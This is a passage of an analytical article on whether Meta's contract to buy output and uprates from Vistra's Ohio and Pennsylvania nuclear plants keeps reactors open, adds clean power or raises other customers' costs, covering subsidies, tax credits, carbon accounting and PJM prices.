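When Vistra announced the contracts, its strategy chief, Stacey Doré, said all three plants had been "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020. If they were still at risk of closing in 2026, Meta is paying to keep a large source of carbon-free power on the grid. *Carbon Abatement Value of Existing Clean Generators* (2025), a report by the economic consultancy Brattle, estimates that a 1,000 MW nuclear plant in PJM avoids 4.2 to 6.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, because fossil-fueled plants would replace most of its output. At that rate, Perry and Davis-Besse together avoid 9 to 14 million tons a year. But if the two reactors would have stayed open anyway, Meta's payments for their existing output mainly raise Vistra's profits.

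### The closure notices of 2018

On 28 March 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, the FirstEnergy subsidiary that then owned the plants, told PJM that it would close all four reactors. It filed for bankruptcy three days later. In its notice to the NRC that April, FirstEnergy Solutions (2018) cited "severe economic challenges" and gave closing dates of May 2020 for Davis-Besse, May 2021 for Perry and Beaver Valley 1, and October 2021 for Beaver Valley 2. Cheap shale gas and subsidized wind power had put nuclear plants in competitive markets under financial pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *FirstEnergy gives notice to deactivate four units*. PJM did not object, concluding in its *Generation Deactivation Notification* (2018) that transmission upgrades would address the effects of the closures and that the units could retire on schedule.

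FirstEnergy Solutions was asking Ohio and Pennsylvania for help at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate the plants' financial trouble. Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, is a better guide. It compares each plant's revenue with its avoidable costs. Its *SOM Section 7* (2025) defines these as the costs an owner must pay each year to keep a plant operating. They include staff and fuel but not the return on money already invested. An owner that expects revenue to stay below avoidable costs saves money by closing the plant.

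The table shows the surplus or shortfall per MWh from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 leave out subsidies.

| Year | Average PJM energy price | Perry | Davis-Besse | Beaver Valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $31.0 | −$7.4 | −$8.4 | $2.6 |
| 2018 | $38.2 | $1.9 | −$0.9 | $13.9 |
| 2019 | $27.3 | −$5.9 | −$6.3 | $3.7 |
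| 2020 | $21.8 | −$15.2 | −$15.1 | −$2.7 |
| 2021 | $39.8 | $6.2 | $5.9 | $15.0 |
| 2022 | $80.1 | $32.0 | $31.6 | $42.4 |
| 2023 | $31.1 | −$9.3 | −$10.0 | $2.1 |
| 2024 | $33.7 | $0.0 | $0.0 | $12.0 |
| 2025 | $50.7 | $11.3 | $11.7 | $21.6 |
| 2027 (forecast) | | $29.1 | $27.7 | $39.4 |
| 2028 (forecast) | | $28.2 | $26.8 | $38.5 |

The two Ohio plants, Perry and Davis-Besse, usually failed to cover their costs. From 2012 to 2020, Perry fell short in seven years out of nine and Davis-Besse in eight. Beaver Valley did much better, probably because its two reactors share staff and other costs, and it had a healthy surplus in the year its owner announced it would close. Utility Dive reported that the monitor's review of 2018 found only three nuclear plants in PJM with a market reason to retire: Perry, Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Exelon shut Three Mile Island's last working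 reactor in 2019 after Pennsylvania failed to pass a subsidy. The threat to close the Ohio plants was therefore credible, but the threat to close Beaver Valley may have had more to do with the bankruptcy and the campaign for subsidies.

### House Bill 6

In July 2019, Ohio passed House Bill 6, which subsidized nuclear plants. *H.B. 6 Final Analysis* (Walters, 2019), written for the state legislature, describes the terms. Electricity customers would pay $150 million a year into a nuclear fund from 2021 to 2027, with household charges of up to 85 cents a month. The fund would pay the plants $9 per MWh, and the state could reduce or stop the payments if a yearly review found that the plants didn't need them. The $9 payment would have covered the Ohio reactors' losses in 2019, but not in 2020.

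FirstEnergy Solutions withdrew the two Ohio closure notices and resumed preparing Davis-Besse for refueling, according to World Nuclear News' *Deactivation notices rescinded for Ohio plants*. The company left bankruptcy in February 2020, renamed Energy Harbor (World Nuclear News' *Beaver Valley deactivation notice rescinded*). On 13 March it withdrew the Beaver Valley notice too. It said the main reason was Pennsylvania's plan to join a regional carbon market, which would raise costs for competing fossil-fuel plants, and warned that it might reconsider closure if the plan failed (Energy Harbor, 2020).

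Doré's statement is therefore only loosely true of 2020. Perry and Davis-Besse had no closing dates after summer 2019, and Beaver Valley had none after March 2020. Beaver Valley is also the only one of the three plants whose existing output Meta did not buy.

In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, with taking bribes to pass the law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio put the bribes at nearly $61 million in *Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2023). FirstEnergy agreed in 2021 to pay a $230 million penalty. After a mistrial in March 2026, a grand jury reindicted FirstEnergy's former chief executive and its former top lobbyist, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026).

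Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidy on 31 March 2021. World Energy reported that two court orders had already blocked collection of the charges, so the plants never received the money. S&P Global (2021) wrote that the repeal left questions about the future of the plants' 2,176 MW, the existing output that Meta would buy five years later. Earlier that year, the market monitor had said it didn't expect the two plants to retire, but it had assumed they would get the subsidy.

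The two Ohio reactors stayed open without the subsidy. Energy Harbor said it no longer needed the money, according to NIRS's *Ohio Ends Nuclear Bailout Scheme*. Financial health wasn't the only reason, because a December 2019 federal order would have restricted how subsidized plants could bid in PJM's capacity auctions, so taking the subsidy might have cost Energy Harbor other revenue. But the company didn't send PJM new closure notices, even though it had just been through the worst year in the monitor's figures for these two reactors. Beaver Valley is also still running without the help it would have received if Pennsylvania had joined the carbon market. Courts blocked the state's entry, and the state gave up on joining in 2025.

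### Vistra's purchase

In March 2023 Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor in a deal worth $3.43 billion (Gallier, 2025, *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*). The Justice Department and the market monitor worried that the purchase would give Vistra too much power over PJM prices, and Vistra offered to sell two other power plants to win approval. It completed the purchase about a year after announcing it.

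The price also covered Energy Harbor's retail business, but the reactors were most of what the company owned. A buyer that expected to close them soon would hardly have paid billions of dollars or given up other plants to get them. Vistra probably wasn't counting on a contract like Meta's either, because in March 2023 technology companies had not yet started signing large contracts for the output of existing reactors. It had better reasons to be optimistic, since PJM's energy price in 2022 had been the highest in at least 25 years and Congress had just passed a tax credit that protected reactors if prices fell again.

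### How the tax credit protects existing reactors

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added section 45U to the tax code. It gives the owners of existing reactors a credit for each MWh they sell from 2024 through 2032. For an owner that meets the law's wage rules, the basic formula is:

Credit per MWh = $15 − 0.8 × (revenue per MWh − $25)

Revenue includes capacity payments. The credit can't exceed $15 or fall below zero, and the law adjusts the dollar amounts for inflation in steps.

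Suppose a reactor earns $33 per MWh. That is $8 over the threshold, so the credit shrinks by $6.40, to $8.60, and the owner receives a total of $41.60. At $25 of revenue the total would be $40, and at $43.75 the credit disappears. Market revenue can therefore fall by almost $19 per MWh, from $43.75 to $25, while the owner's total falls by less than $4. The credit thus works much like a price floor, although the owner bears any further loss if revenue drops below $25.

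Whether the floor is high enough depends on what the reactors cost to run. In 2023, before the credit began, energy in PJM averaged $31 per MWh and capacity added about $2 in Perry's part of the grid. The monitor found that Perry fell $9 short of covering its avoidable costs, which implies they were around $42. This is a rough estimate, because Perry's own energy price differs from the PJM average and Vistra doesn't publish each plant's costs. If it is about right, the tax credit brings the Ohio reactors close to breaking even in a weak market.

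The monitor's 2024 results support this. The results for Perry and Davis-Besse were both almost exactly zero. Perry's was about $9 better than the year before, although the average energy price had risen by less than $3 and capacity payments had fallen. The new credit probably accounts for most of the improvement.

If 2020 market prices returned, Perry would earn about $26 per MWh from energy and capacity. The credit would raise that to about $40, leaving a loss of roughly $2 per MWh, compared with a loss of $15 in 2020. Few owners would close a reactor over a loss of $2 per MWh if they expected prices to recover.

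Meta is probably paying $75 to $100 per MWh, and at that price the reactors earn far too much to receive the credit. Through 2032, the contract therefore protects Vistra against a risk that the federal government had already largely covered.

### Why closure had become unlikely by 2026

By the time Vistra signed with Meta, the reactors were also making money without the credit. For 2027, Monitoring Analytics forecasts a surplus of $288 million at Perry and $197 million at Davis-Besse before any subsidy, so closing both would give up about $485 million that year. The forecast is based on market prices and presumably excludes Meta's payments. It implies market revenue of about $70 per MWh, at the top of the range used earlier to estimate Meta's price.

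Prices are high mainly because of the growth of data centers. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, said their effects on prices "have been very large and are not reversible," according to E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*. Meta's own data centers are part of that growth, and they would presumably have needed electricity even without the Vistra deal. The deal should therefore be compared with a case in which Meta's demand remains and Vistra sells the power to the market.

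If Meta had walked away, another technology company might well have signed a similar contract for Perry and Davis-Besse. Amazon had already agreed to buy half of Comanche Peak's output, and Doré has since told investors that talks with customers about Vistra's existing nuclear plants are continuing.

The owners' licensing decisions also suggest that the reactors would have stayed open without Meta. The NRC had granted Perry's first license renewal before the Meta deal, and Vistra had already told the agency that it planned to apply for 80-year licenses. An application by itself doesn't prove that an owner will keep a plant open, since it costs little compared with the value of having the choice. But an owner planning to close Perry could have let the original license expire in 2026.

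### What could still have closed them

The best argument on Vistra's behalf is that two or three good years are weak evidence about the next 20. PJM's average energy price fell by $32 per MWh between 2008 and 2009 and by $49 between 2022 and 2023. Either drop would wipe out the surplus the monitor forecasts for Perry in 2027. According to Monitoring Analytics, all of PJM's nuclear units covered their avoidable costs in 2021 and 2022, but only 14 percent did in 2023. Prices could fall sharply again if data centers need less power than their builders expect, or if companies build many gas plants to serve them.

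An owner also has to commit money before it knows what the power will earn. Reactors run for up to two years between refuelings, and the owner has to pay for the fuel in advance. FirstEnergy Solutions said in 2018 that preparing to close a plant could take more than two years, and that it would have to start deciding in mid-2019 whether to refuel or shut down. Replacing old equipment and renewing a license require commitments even further ahead. Vistra had fixed the price of only 58 percent of its expected generation for 2028, two years away. A 20-year contract gives it long-term certainty about revenue that the market does not offer.

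The timing strengthens this argument. The federal tax credit ends after 2032, and the licenses for Beaver Valley 1 and Davis-Besse expire in 2036 and 2037, so Vistra has to decide how much to spend on keeping the reactors running at about the time it loses the credit's protection against low prices. Sustained low prices then could make it easy to choose to close Davis-Besse, because Vistra would only have to let the license expire. Ohio might not offer another subsidy either. Todd Snitchler, who heads a trade group for competing power companies, told S&P Global in 2021 that lawmakers were highly unlikely to return to such an unpopular policy. His members had opposed the subsidy, but after the bribery case he was probably right.

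The reply is weakened by the possibility that Congress will extend the tax credit, as it often does with energy credits, and by the fact that owners have sought long extensions without a technology company behind them. In July 2018, while FirstEnergy Solutions was trying to close its reactors, Exelon applied to run Peach Bottom, a merchant plant in the same market, for a total of 80 years. But Peach Bottom has two reactors, which makes it cheaper to run per MWh than single-reactor plants like Perry and Davis-Besse. Exelon was about to close its own single reactor at Three Mile Island.

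### The Clinton comparison

Meta's 2025 contract for the Clinton reactor in Illinois looks like a clearer case of a company keeping a plant open. In 2016, Clinton's owner announced that it would close the plant in 2017, but changed its mind when Illinois created its subsidy. The subsidy is worth about $10 per MWh, and NIRS points out that Meta's payments begin just as it ends in 2027. Without Meta's payments, Clinton would lose income it has relied on for ten years.

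Ohio repealed its nuclear subsidy almost five years before the Vistra deal, without having paid the plants anything. The reactors had run on market revenue since then, with help from the federal credit when prices were low, so Meta's payments do not replace a state subsidy.

Even Clinton might have survived, since its owner faces a much better market than it did in 2016. Monitoring Analytics estimates that Quad Cities, another Illinois plant whose state subsidy ends in 2027, will still have a surplus of almost $28 per MWh in 2028. Quad Cities has two reactors and sells into PJM, so Clinton's surplus would probably be smaller. If Clinton costs about as much to run as Perry and earns the roughly $50 per MWh that Jefferies's estimate implies, its surplus without Meta would be about $8 per MWh, which is thin but not a reason to close. The Clinton contract shows that a technology company can replace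 a subsidy, but losing the subsidy would not necessarily have closed the plant.

### Before the mid-2030s

Without Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse would almost certainly have kept running through 2032. Both were profitable and had valid licenses, Vistra had recently paid a great deal for them, and the tax credit would have offset most of the losses if power prices collapsed. A serious accident or an expensive equipment failure could still have closed one of them, but Meta's contract doesn't prevent those either.

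The years from 2033 to 2036 are a little less certain because the credit will have ended. If prices fell to their 2020 level in real terms, the two reactors would lose more than $250 million a year in today's money. Owners don't usually close a reactor after one bad year, though. Perry and Davis-Besse failed to cover their costs in five of the six years before FirstEnergy Solutions gave notice that it would close them, and the earliest closing date was two years after that. Even if prices collapsed as soon as the credit ended, an owner that patient would probably keep both reactors open until the late 2030s.

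### After the mid-2030s

Meta's contract could affect whether Davis-Besse keeps running after its license expires in 2037. It is the smallest of the four reactors and has no second unit to share its costs, and its cracked shield building could make a renewal more expensive. If it had no long-term buyer, Vistra would have to decide whether to invest in another 20 years of operation without knowing what the power would sell for.

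License renewal looks more likely than not even without Meta. If the surplus in the late 2030s were only $10 per MWh, a third of the monitor's forecast for 2027, Davis-Besse's surplus would be about $73 million a year. That could justify applying for renewal, but perhaps not buying much expensive new equipment.

Perry is less likely to depend on Meta, because the reactor's license lasts until 2046, about when Meta's purchase of its existing output ends. Vistra could run it from year to year without a new license and would have to close it early only if prices stayed low for a long time. Beaver Valley 1 needs a renewal by 2036, but the plant earns about $10 per MWh more than the Ohio reactors, and Meta is paying only for the plant's uprates.

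Davis-Besse's output after 2037 is about a fifth of the existing output Meta is due to buy, assuming that each plant's deliveries last 20 years. So even if Davis-Besse would certainly have closed when its license expired, about four-fifths of the existing output would probably have been generated without Meta. If the chance of closure was one in four, the contract would be responsible, on average, for about 5 percent of the existing output.

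## Does the contract add clean power?

A purchase has additionality if it causes clean generation that would not otherwise have happened. The amount is a simple subtraction:

Additional generation = clean generation with the contract − clean generation without it

The comparison between output with and without the contract has to hold everything else constant, including how much electricity Meta's data centers use. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract, so the answer is often a probability. If a contract raises the chance that a reactor runs in some year from 75 to 100 percent, a quarter of that year's output is additional on average.

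### Clean, matched and supported power

Much of what supporters say about the Vistra deal is true but doesn't show whether the deal adds clean power. For example, they say that Perry's output is carbon-free, which it would be no matter who paid for it.

The plants' output also suits Meta's needs hour by hour. Hourly matching means that a buyer's contracted plants produce at least as much as the buyer uses in every hour. Perry and Davis-Besse together could supply twice Prometheus's projected computing load of 1,022 MW, and Davis-Besse's 908 MW would cover 89 percent of that load while Perry was shut for refueling. But hourly matching doesn't show that a contract adds clean power, because reactors that would have run anyway can match a load without adding anything to the grid. A new wind farm can add millions of megawatt-hours a year even if it leaves its buyer unmatched on calm nights.

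Meta's payments for existing output also raise Vistra's earnings by $433 million to $541 million a year, by the earlier estimate. That money adds clean power only if it leads Vistra to do something with its reactors that it would not have done at market prices.

Vistra said in its announcement that "more than 15%" of the contracted capacity would be new to PJM, roughly the uprates' share. It did not describe the rest as new.

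### Separating the contract from the data centers

Meta is adding demand in Ohio at about the time it starts paying for Perry, and the two have separate effects on the grid. NIRS argues that AI data centers make the grid dirtier because fossil-fueled plants are largely meeting their growing demand. Finding the contract's effect requires comparing the grid with and without the contract, assuming the same data centers in both cases.

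The comparison needs a marginal emission rate, which measures how much more carbon dioxide the grid emits when demand rises by one MWh. Reactors and wind farms already run whenever they can, so most of the extra power comes from gas and coal plants. According to PJM's *Marginal Emissions*, the grid operator multiplies each marginal plant's average emission rate by that plant's percentage share at a location, then adds the results. If a gas plant emitting 0.4 metric tons per MWh has a 70 percent share and a coal plant emitting 1.0 has the other 30 percent, the marginal rate is 0.58 metric tons per MWh.

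Brattle estimates that a 1,000 MW reactor in PJM avoids 4.2 million to 6.5 million tons a year, or 0.52 to 0.81 tons per MWh assuming a 92 percent capacity factor. EPA's *eGRID2023 Summary Tables* (2025) gives a national rate of 1,394 pounds, or 0.63 tons, per MWh for "non-baseload" generation, roughly the output of plants that don't run around the clock. Because 0.63 is close to the middle of Brattle's range, it is a reasonable yearly figure for PJM too.

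Suppose that Meta's new data centers use 17.5 million MWh a year, the same as the existing output Meta is buying. Suppose also that all the uprates are finished and would not have happened without Meta. The table shows the change in yearly emissions, in millions of tons, compared with having neither the contract nor the data centers.

| | No new data centers | New data centers |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | +11.1 |
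| Contract | −2.2 | +8.9 |

The data centers add 11.1 million tons, and the contract avoids 2.2 million tons, all from the uprates. Neither amount depends on the other. Until Perry's uprate is finished in about 2031, both rows would read 0 and +11.1. With Brattle's range instead of 0.63, the data centers add 9 million to 14 million tons and the uprates avoid 1.8 million to 2.8 million.

The table's figures apply if Perry and Davis-Besse would have kept running without the contract. If the plants would instead have closed, both figures in the top row would be 11.1 million tons higher, and the difference would be due to the contract. But by 2026, the plants had become very unlikely to close before the mid-2030s.

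The two effects would also be harder to separate if Meta had built the data centers only because it had the contract, because the contract would then be a partial cause of the 11.1 million tons. Energy Connects quotes Meta's head of energy, Urvi Parekh, as saying that failing to generate more electricity could slow the growth of AI. But Meta announced Prometheus six months before the Vistra deal, and buying power from reactors that are already running doesn't generate more electricity.

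A single marginal emissions rate gives only a rough estimate for changes this large. PJM warns that a significant change in dispatch could change which plants are marginal, and the data centers' 17.5 million MWh a year averages 2,000 MW. Over several years, demand also affects which plants companies build and close. If new gas plants emitting about 0.4 tons per MWh end up meeting the extra demand, the data centers would add about 7 million tons a year and the uprates would avoid 1.4 million.

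### Existing output, before and after the licenses expire

Because the reactors would almost certainly have stayed open anyway, the existing output adds almost nothing for the first ten years.

Davis-Besse after 2037 is the main exception. The reactor produces about 7.3 million MWh a year. If there is a one-in-four chance that it would close without the contract, the contract adds an average of about 1.8 million MWh a year. That avoids 1.2 million tons of CO2 a year at today's marginal emissions rate. If modern gas plants would otherwise replace the reactor, the avoided emissions would be closer to 0.7 million tons.

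The contract might also help keep Beaver Valley 1 open past 2036, even though Meta isn't buying that reactor's existing output. Once Vistra has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an uprate there, it has more to lose by letting the license expire. Raising the chance of renewal by five percentage points would add almost 0.4 million MWh a year on average, about two-thirds as much as the uprate. But Beaver Valley earns more than the Ohio plants, so it may be unlikely to close even without the contract.

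### Would Vistra have done the uprates anyway?

The uprates are much more likely to be additional because they don't exist yet. If Vistra's chief executive is right that Meta's commitment made the investment possible, the contract adds about 3.5 million MWh a year. That added power could outlast Meta's payments, since renewed licenses would run until at least 2056.

The plants' history suggests that uprates don't require contracts like Meta's. Earlier owners uprated all four reactors between 2000 and 2008, long before technology companies started signing large contracts for nuclear power. Those uprates added some 720 MW of heat, enough for about 240 MW of electricity. Most of the roughly 8,000 MW that uprates have added nationwide also came before such contracts.

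These precedents are weaker than they look. Some of the owners were regulated utilities that could recover their costs from customers, which Vistra can't do with its merchant plants. Some of the uprates were cheap, including the small one at Davis-Besse. Exelon canceled its planned uprates at LaSalle and Limerick when power prices fell, a risk that a long contract removes. The current uprates are also an imperfect comparison, because a technology company is backing some of the largest, such as those in Constellation's contract with Google.

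Another test is whether the uprates would be profitable at market prices. This assumes they cost $2.1 billion, as estimated earlier, and add $5 per MWh to running costs. The table shows yearly earnings as a percentage of that investment, with and without the federal production tax credit of about $30 per MWh, which lasts ten years.

| Revenue from the added output | Without the tax credit | With the tax credit |
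|---|---|---|
| $26 per MWh, as in 2020 | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| $50 per MWh | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| $70 per MWh | 11% | 16% |
| Meta's payments, as estimated earlier | 13–18% | 18–23% |

With the tax credit and market revenue of $50 to $70, the uprates look like a decent investment even without Meta. They look like a poor one if prices return to their 2020 level, and Vistra would have to spend the money years before knowing what prices it would get. A cautious owner might have uprated Perry, where the gain is largest, and put off the rest.

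The planned $4.2 billion federal loan would make the work cheaper to finance, but it doesn't show that Vistra could have done the work without Meta. The Department of Energy made its offer nine months after the companies signed, and any lender would prefer a borrower with a 20-year customer. The loan also creates a double-counting problem, because the department and Meta both take credit for the same 433 MW. If Vistra needed both of them, each can say that the uprates would have failed without it, but the grid still gains 433 MW, not 866. If either would have been enough, Vistra could have completed the uprates with the loan alone.

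Without a corporate buyer, Vistra would probably have built some of the 433 MW of uprates, but later. If it would have built half, the contract adds about 1.7 million MWh a year and avoids 1.1 million tons of CO2. If Meta only brought all the uprates forward by five years, the contract adds five years of their output, about 17.5 million MWh in total, which is what Perry and Davis-Besse already produce in one year. In 2035 and 2036, when all the uprates are running, about 8 percent of the power Meta buys would be additional if the contract caused half of them, and about 17 percent if it caused all of them.

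### What Meta can report

Companies usually calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that also underlies a growing number of disclosure laws. Its "Scope 2" covers emissions from purchased electricity. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the current rules, from 2015, require companies to report these emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emission rate of the grid where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the power that the company has contracted to buy.

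The average rate is much lower than the marginal rate because it includes reactors and wind farms. Energy Harbor (2025), now Vistra's subsidiary, told retail customers in Maryland that PJM's mix emitted 754 pounds, or 0.34 tons, per MWh in the year to June 2025. Meta might use a figure for a smaller region around Ohio, but PJM's rate is close enough to compare the methods for 17.5 million MWh of data center load.

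| Measure | Million tons a year |
|---|---|
| Meta's location-based emissions | 6.0 |
| Meta's market-based emissions, if it holds the reactors' certificates | 0 |
| Emissions that the data centers cause, at the marginal rate | 11.1 |
| Emissions that buying the existing output avoids, if the reactors would have run anyway | 0 |

Meta could properly report zero emissions under the market-based method even though the purchase avoids none. The method divides up responsibility for past emissions and doesn't estimate what emissions would have been without the contract.

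The 6 million tons would then move from Meta's account to other customers' accounts, leaving the grid's emissions unchanged. Energy Harbor's label describes its power as PJM's "residual mix", which is what remains after other buyers have claimed particular plants. A label from Talen Energy (2024) with the same emission rate shows that 32 percent of the mix is nuclear. When Meta claims Perry and Davis-Besse, their output should leave the mix, and the emission rate for everyone still using it should rise by about 2 percent.

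*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's electricity use rose 35 percent in 2025, and that the company has matched all of its use with clean and renewable energy since 2020. To keep doing so as its use grows, Meta needs more clean electricity every year. It says it has contracted for more than 30 GW, but less than half of that capacity is running, according to *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). Vistra's reactors are already running, so they can supply clean-energy certificates while Meta waits for its other projects.

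The reactors can give Meta only limited help with its climate goals, though. The company's total emissions, including its supply chain, rose 45 percent in 2025 to 11.9 million tons, or 21.7 million with the location-based method. Clancy attributes much of the increase to purchased goods and construction, whose emissions a power contract doesn't reduce. In November 2026 Meta said it was reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030.

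S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft, by contrast, has moved away from buying certificates separately from power, in favor of investing in new generation. Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity rose tenfold in 2025.

### The new carbon accounting rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising these rules, and the outcome will affect what Meta can claim from the Vistra contract. In a consultation from October 2025 to January 2026, the organization proposed that large companies match certificates to their electricity use every hour instead of over a year. The plants would also have to be located where they could plausibly deliver power to the company. The consultation received nearly 1,100 responses, and support for both changes was low. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70 percent of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching gave it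 little or no support, and that only 12 percent of companies were in favor.

Neither change would require a plant to be new. Some respondents also wanted an incrementality requirement, the Protocol's term for a rule that would allow claims only from newer clean energy projects. Each possible rule would treat the Vistra contract differently.

| Possible rule | Existing output | Uprates |
|---|---|---|
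| Hourly matching | Passes easily, except during some shutdowns | Same |
| Deliverability | Should pass for data centers in PJM | Same |
| Exemption for older contracts | Depends on the cutoff date | Same |
| Incrementality | Would probably fail | Could pass |

Hourly matching would help Meta compared with companies that rely on solar power, but a deliverability rule could hurt it. If Prometheus were Meta's only load in PJM and ran at 1,022 MW all year, it would use about 9 million MWh, leaving 8.5 million MWh of surplus certificates. Without a deliverability rule, Meta could use them for its data centers in Louisiana. Harder reports that the utility Entergy plans more than 5,200 MW of gas plants there to serve the company.

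The proposals would also give utility customers a share of the claim when they are required to pay for a plant. That shouldn't affect Perry and Davis-Besse, since Ohio repealed its nuclear subsidy.

In 2022 Meta joined Amazon and other companies in the Emissions First Partnership, which wanted the rules to focus on the emissions that purchases avoid. During the revision, a group of companies asked the Protocol to make the hourly and deliverability requirements optional, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol*. They argued that a mandatory hourly rule would discourage long-term purchases on a large scale.

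In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several market-based approaches, so it has neither adopted nor rejected hourly matching. A second consultation was expected later in the year and a new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). That consultation does not appear to have opened by early December.

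GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* says a different working group is developing a way to report avoided emissions separately from a company's ordinary emissions account. Additionality belongs in that kind of report. For the Vistra deal, Meta would have to estimate what would have happened to each reactor and uprate without the contract, and the existing output would account for few of the avoided emissions.

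### Can buying from old plants lead to new ones?

Meta's purchase could still add clean power indirectly if it leaves other companies with fewer existing plants to buy from. Whether it adds any depends on how scarce clean-energy certificates are.

Suppose existing plants produce 100 million certificates a year whatever the price, and developers build new plants only when buyers want more than that. The table shows what happens when Meta buys 15 million certificates from existing plants.

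| Other buyers' demand | Total demand with Meta | New clean output without Meta | New clean output with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 75 million | 0 | 0 |
| 95 million | 110 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 110 million | 125 million | 10 million | 25 million |

In the first row, Meta claims certificates that nobody else wanted, so its purchase adds no clean power. In the last, other buyers have to pay for 15 million MWh of new output because of Meta's purchase, which adds as much as if Meta had bought from new plants itself. In practice, some buyers would drop out when the price rose, so less output would be added.

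PJM looks more like the first row. Nuclear power still makes up 32 percent of the residual mix, which means far more nuclear output is available than companies have claimed. Perry and Davis-Besse produce only about 7 percent of PJM's nuclear power, so Meta's purchase by itself leaves plenty for others. That could change if technology companies buy the output of most of the remaining reactors, or if new rules restrict which plants a company can use. Buying from a new plant has a more direct effect, if the developer wouldn't have built it anyway.

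### The case for paying for old reactors

Defenders of the deal can reasonably argue that additionality is too narrow a test. If Perry and Davis-Besse closed, the grid would emit 9 million to 14 million more tons a year, and reopening a reactor after its owner has started dismantling it is extremely hard. Paying to avoid even a small chance of closure could be worthwhile. A buyer that waits until closure is imminent may be too late, since owners plan years ahead. Helping only plants that are about to close would also reward owners for threatening to close them, as FirstEnergy Solutions did in Ohio.

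The power industry adds that private investors are carrying the risk. In Power Magazine's *Meta Locks In Up to 6.6 GW of Nuclear Power*, Todd Snitchler, whose trade group includes Vistra, says the investments add megawatts without guaranteed cost recovery or extra charges on captive customers. He has an interest in saying so because his group opposes more state intervention in the market. He also leaves out the federal loan and tax credits. Still, Ohio households aren't paying for this deal through a nuclear surcharge like the one House Bill 6 would have imposed.

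The case for the insurance depends on its price. Meta pays an estimated $25 to $31 per MWh more for the existing output than Vistra would otherwise have earned. If all of that output depended on the contract, the premium would come to $40 to $50 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, which many people would consider a bargain. If 5 percent of it did, the cost would be $800 to $1,000 per ton. Some of the premium pays for other things, such as protection from rising power prices, so not all of it should count as climate spending. Even so, buying the existing output is probably an expensive way to cut emissions.

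A better defense is that Meta may have had to buy the existing output to get the uprates. Vistra would prefer to sell both, and Meta would then be paying a premium on old power to bring about new power. That premium would cover the uprates' estimated $2.1 billion cost in four or five years, which would be a generous incentive. But the companies didn't tie the two together at Beaver Valley, where Meta bought 140 MW of uprates and none of the existing output.

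## Does the deal take power from other grid users?

Perry and Davis-Besse would almost certainly have kept running without Meta, and other customers would have kept using their electricity. It is natural to ask whether Meta is now taking that electricity away from them. That could mean four things:

- Less electricity physically reaches other customers.
- Other customers pay more for energy.
- Other customers pay more for capacity.
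- Other buyers lose the chance to sign long-term contracts with these plants.

The contract's only effect on other grid users is that they can no longer buy the same power under long-term contracts. New data centers raise energy and capacity prices for everyone, whether or not their owners have bought a reactor's output.

### Physical supply

Meta's agreement is front-of-the-meter, which means the reactors keep feeding the public grid and Meta draws its power from it. The Perry reactor costs the same to run with or without the contract, so Vistra has no reason to raise the price at which it offers the reactor's power or to run it less.

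Other customers could still get less electricity in a severe shortage, when PJM would order utilities to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. New data centers make such a shortage more likely if supply doesn't keep up. But the contract wouldn't by itself spare Meta's data centers from the cuts, because they would still be customers of the local utility like any others.

### Energy prices

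In the earlier example of a small grid, plant owners offered 1,200 MW from a reactor at $10 per MWh, 1,000 MW from a modern gas plant at $30, and 1,000 MW from an older gas plant at $45. Suppose the grid also has 1,000 MW of gas turbines, built for peak hours and offered at $80. Existing customers use 3,000 MW, and a new data center needs 500 MW.

| Situation | Reactor output reaching the grid | Market price per MWh | Other customers' cost per hour |
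|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 1,200 MW | $45 | $135,000 |
| Data center without a contract | 1,200 MW | $80 | $240,000 |
| Data center with a contract for reactor power | 1,200 MW | $80 | $240,000 |
| Data center beside the reactor, taking 500 MW directly | 700 MW | $80 | $240,000 |
| Data center with a contract, after a 350 MW uprate | 1,550 MW | $45 | $135,000 |

The three cheapest plants can produce 3,200 MW. With the data center, customers need 3,500 MW, so PJM has to run the turbines, and everyone's price rises to $80 per MWh. If the data center buys its 500 MW from the reactor at $70, it saves $10 per MWh and the reactor's owner earns $10 less. The other customers pay $80 either way. Their price falls back to $45 only if the reactor's owner adds enough output that PJM no longer needs the turbines.

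A single data center would not realistically raise the price from $45 to $80, because PJM has hundreds of plants and many of their offers are close together. But if the average price rose by even $1 per MWh, PJM's 828 million MWh a year would cost $828 million more.

PJM's wholesale costs, which include energy, capacity and transmission, have risen much faster than that. By late August they had reached $56.7 billion for 2026, up 46 percent, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centers' 9 percent share of the costs doesn't measure how much they have added to everyone else's bills, which depends on what prices would have been without them.

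The contract could even lower energy prices, though probably only slightly. A company that owns many plants can sometimes profit by holding one back, if this raises the price it gets for the others' power. If Vistra has sold the output of Perry and Davis-Besse at a fixed price, it gains less from a higher market price and so has less reason to hold back a plant.

### Co-location

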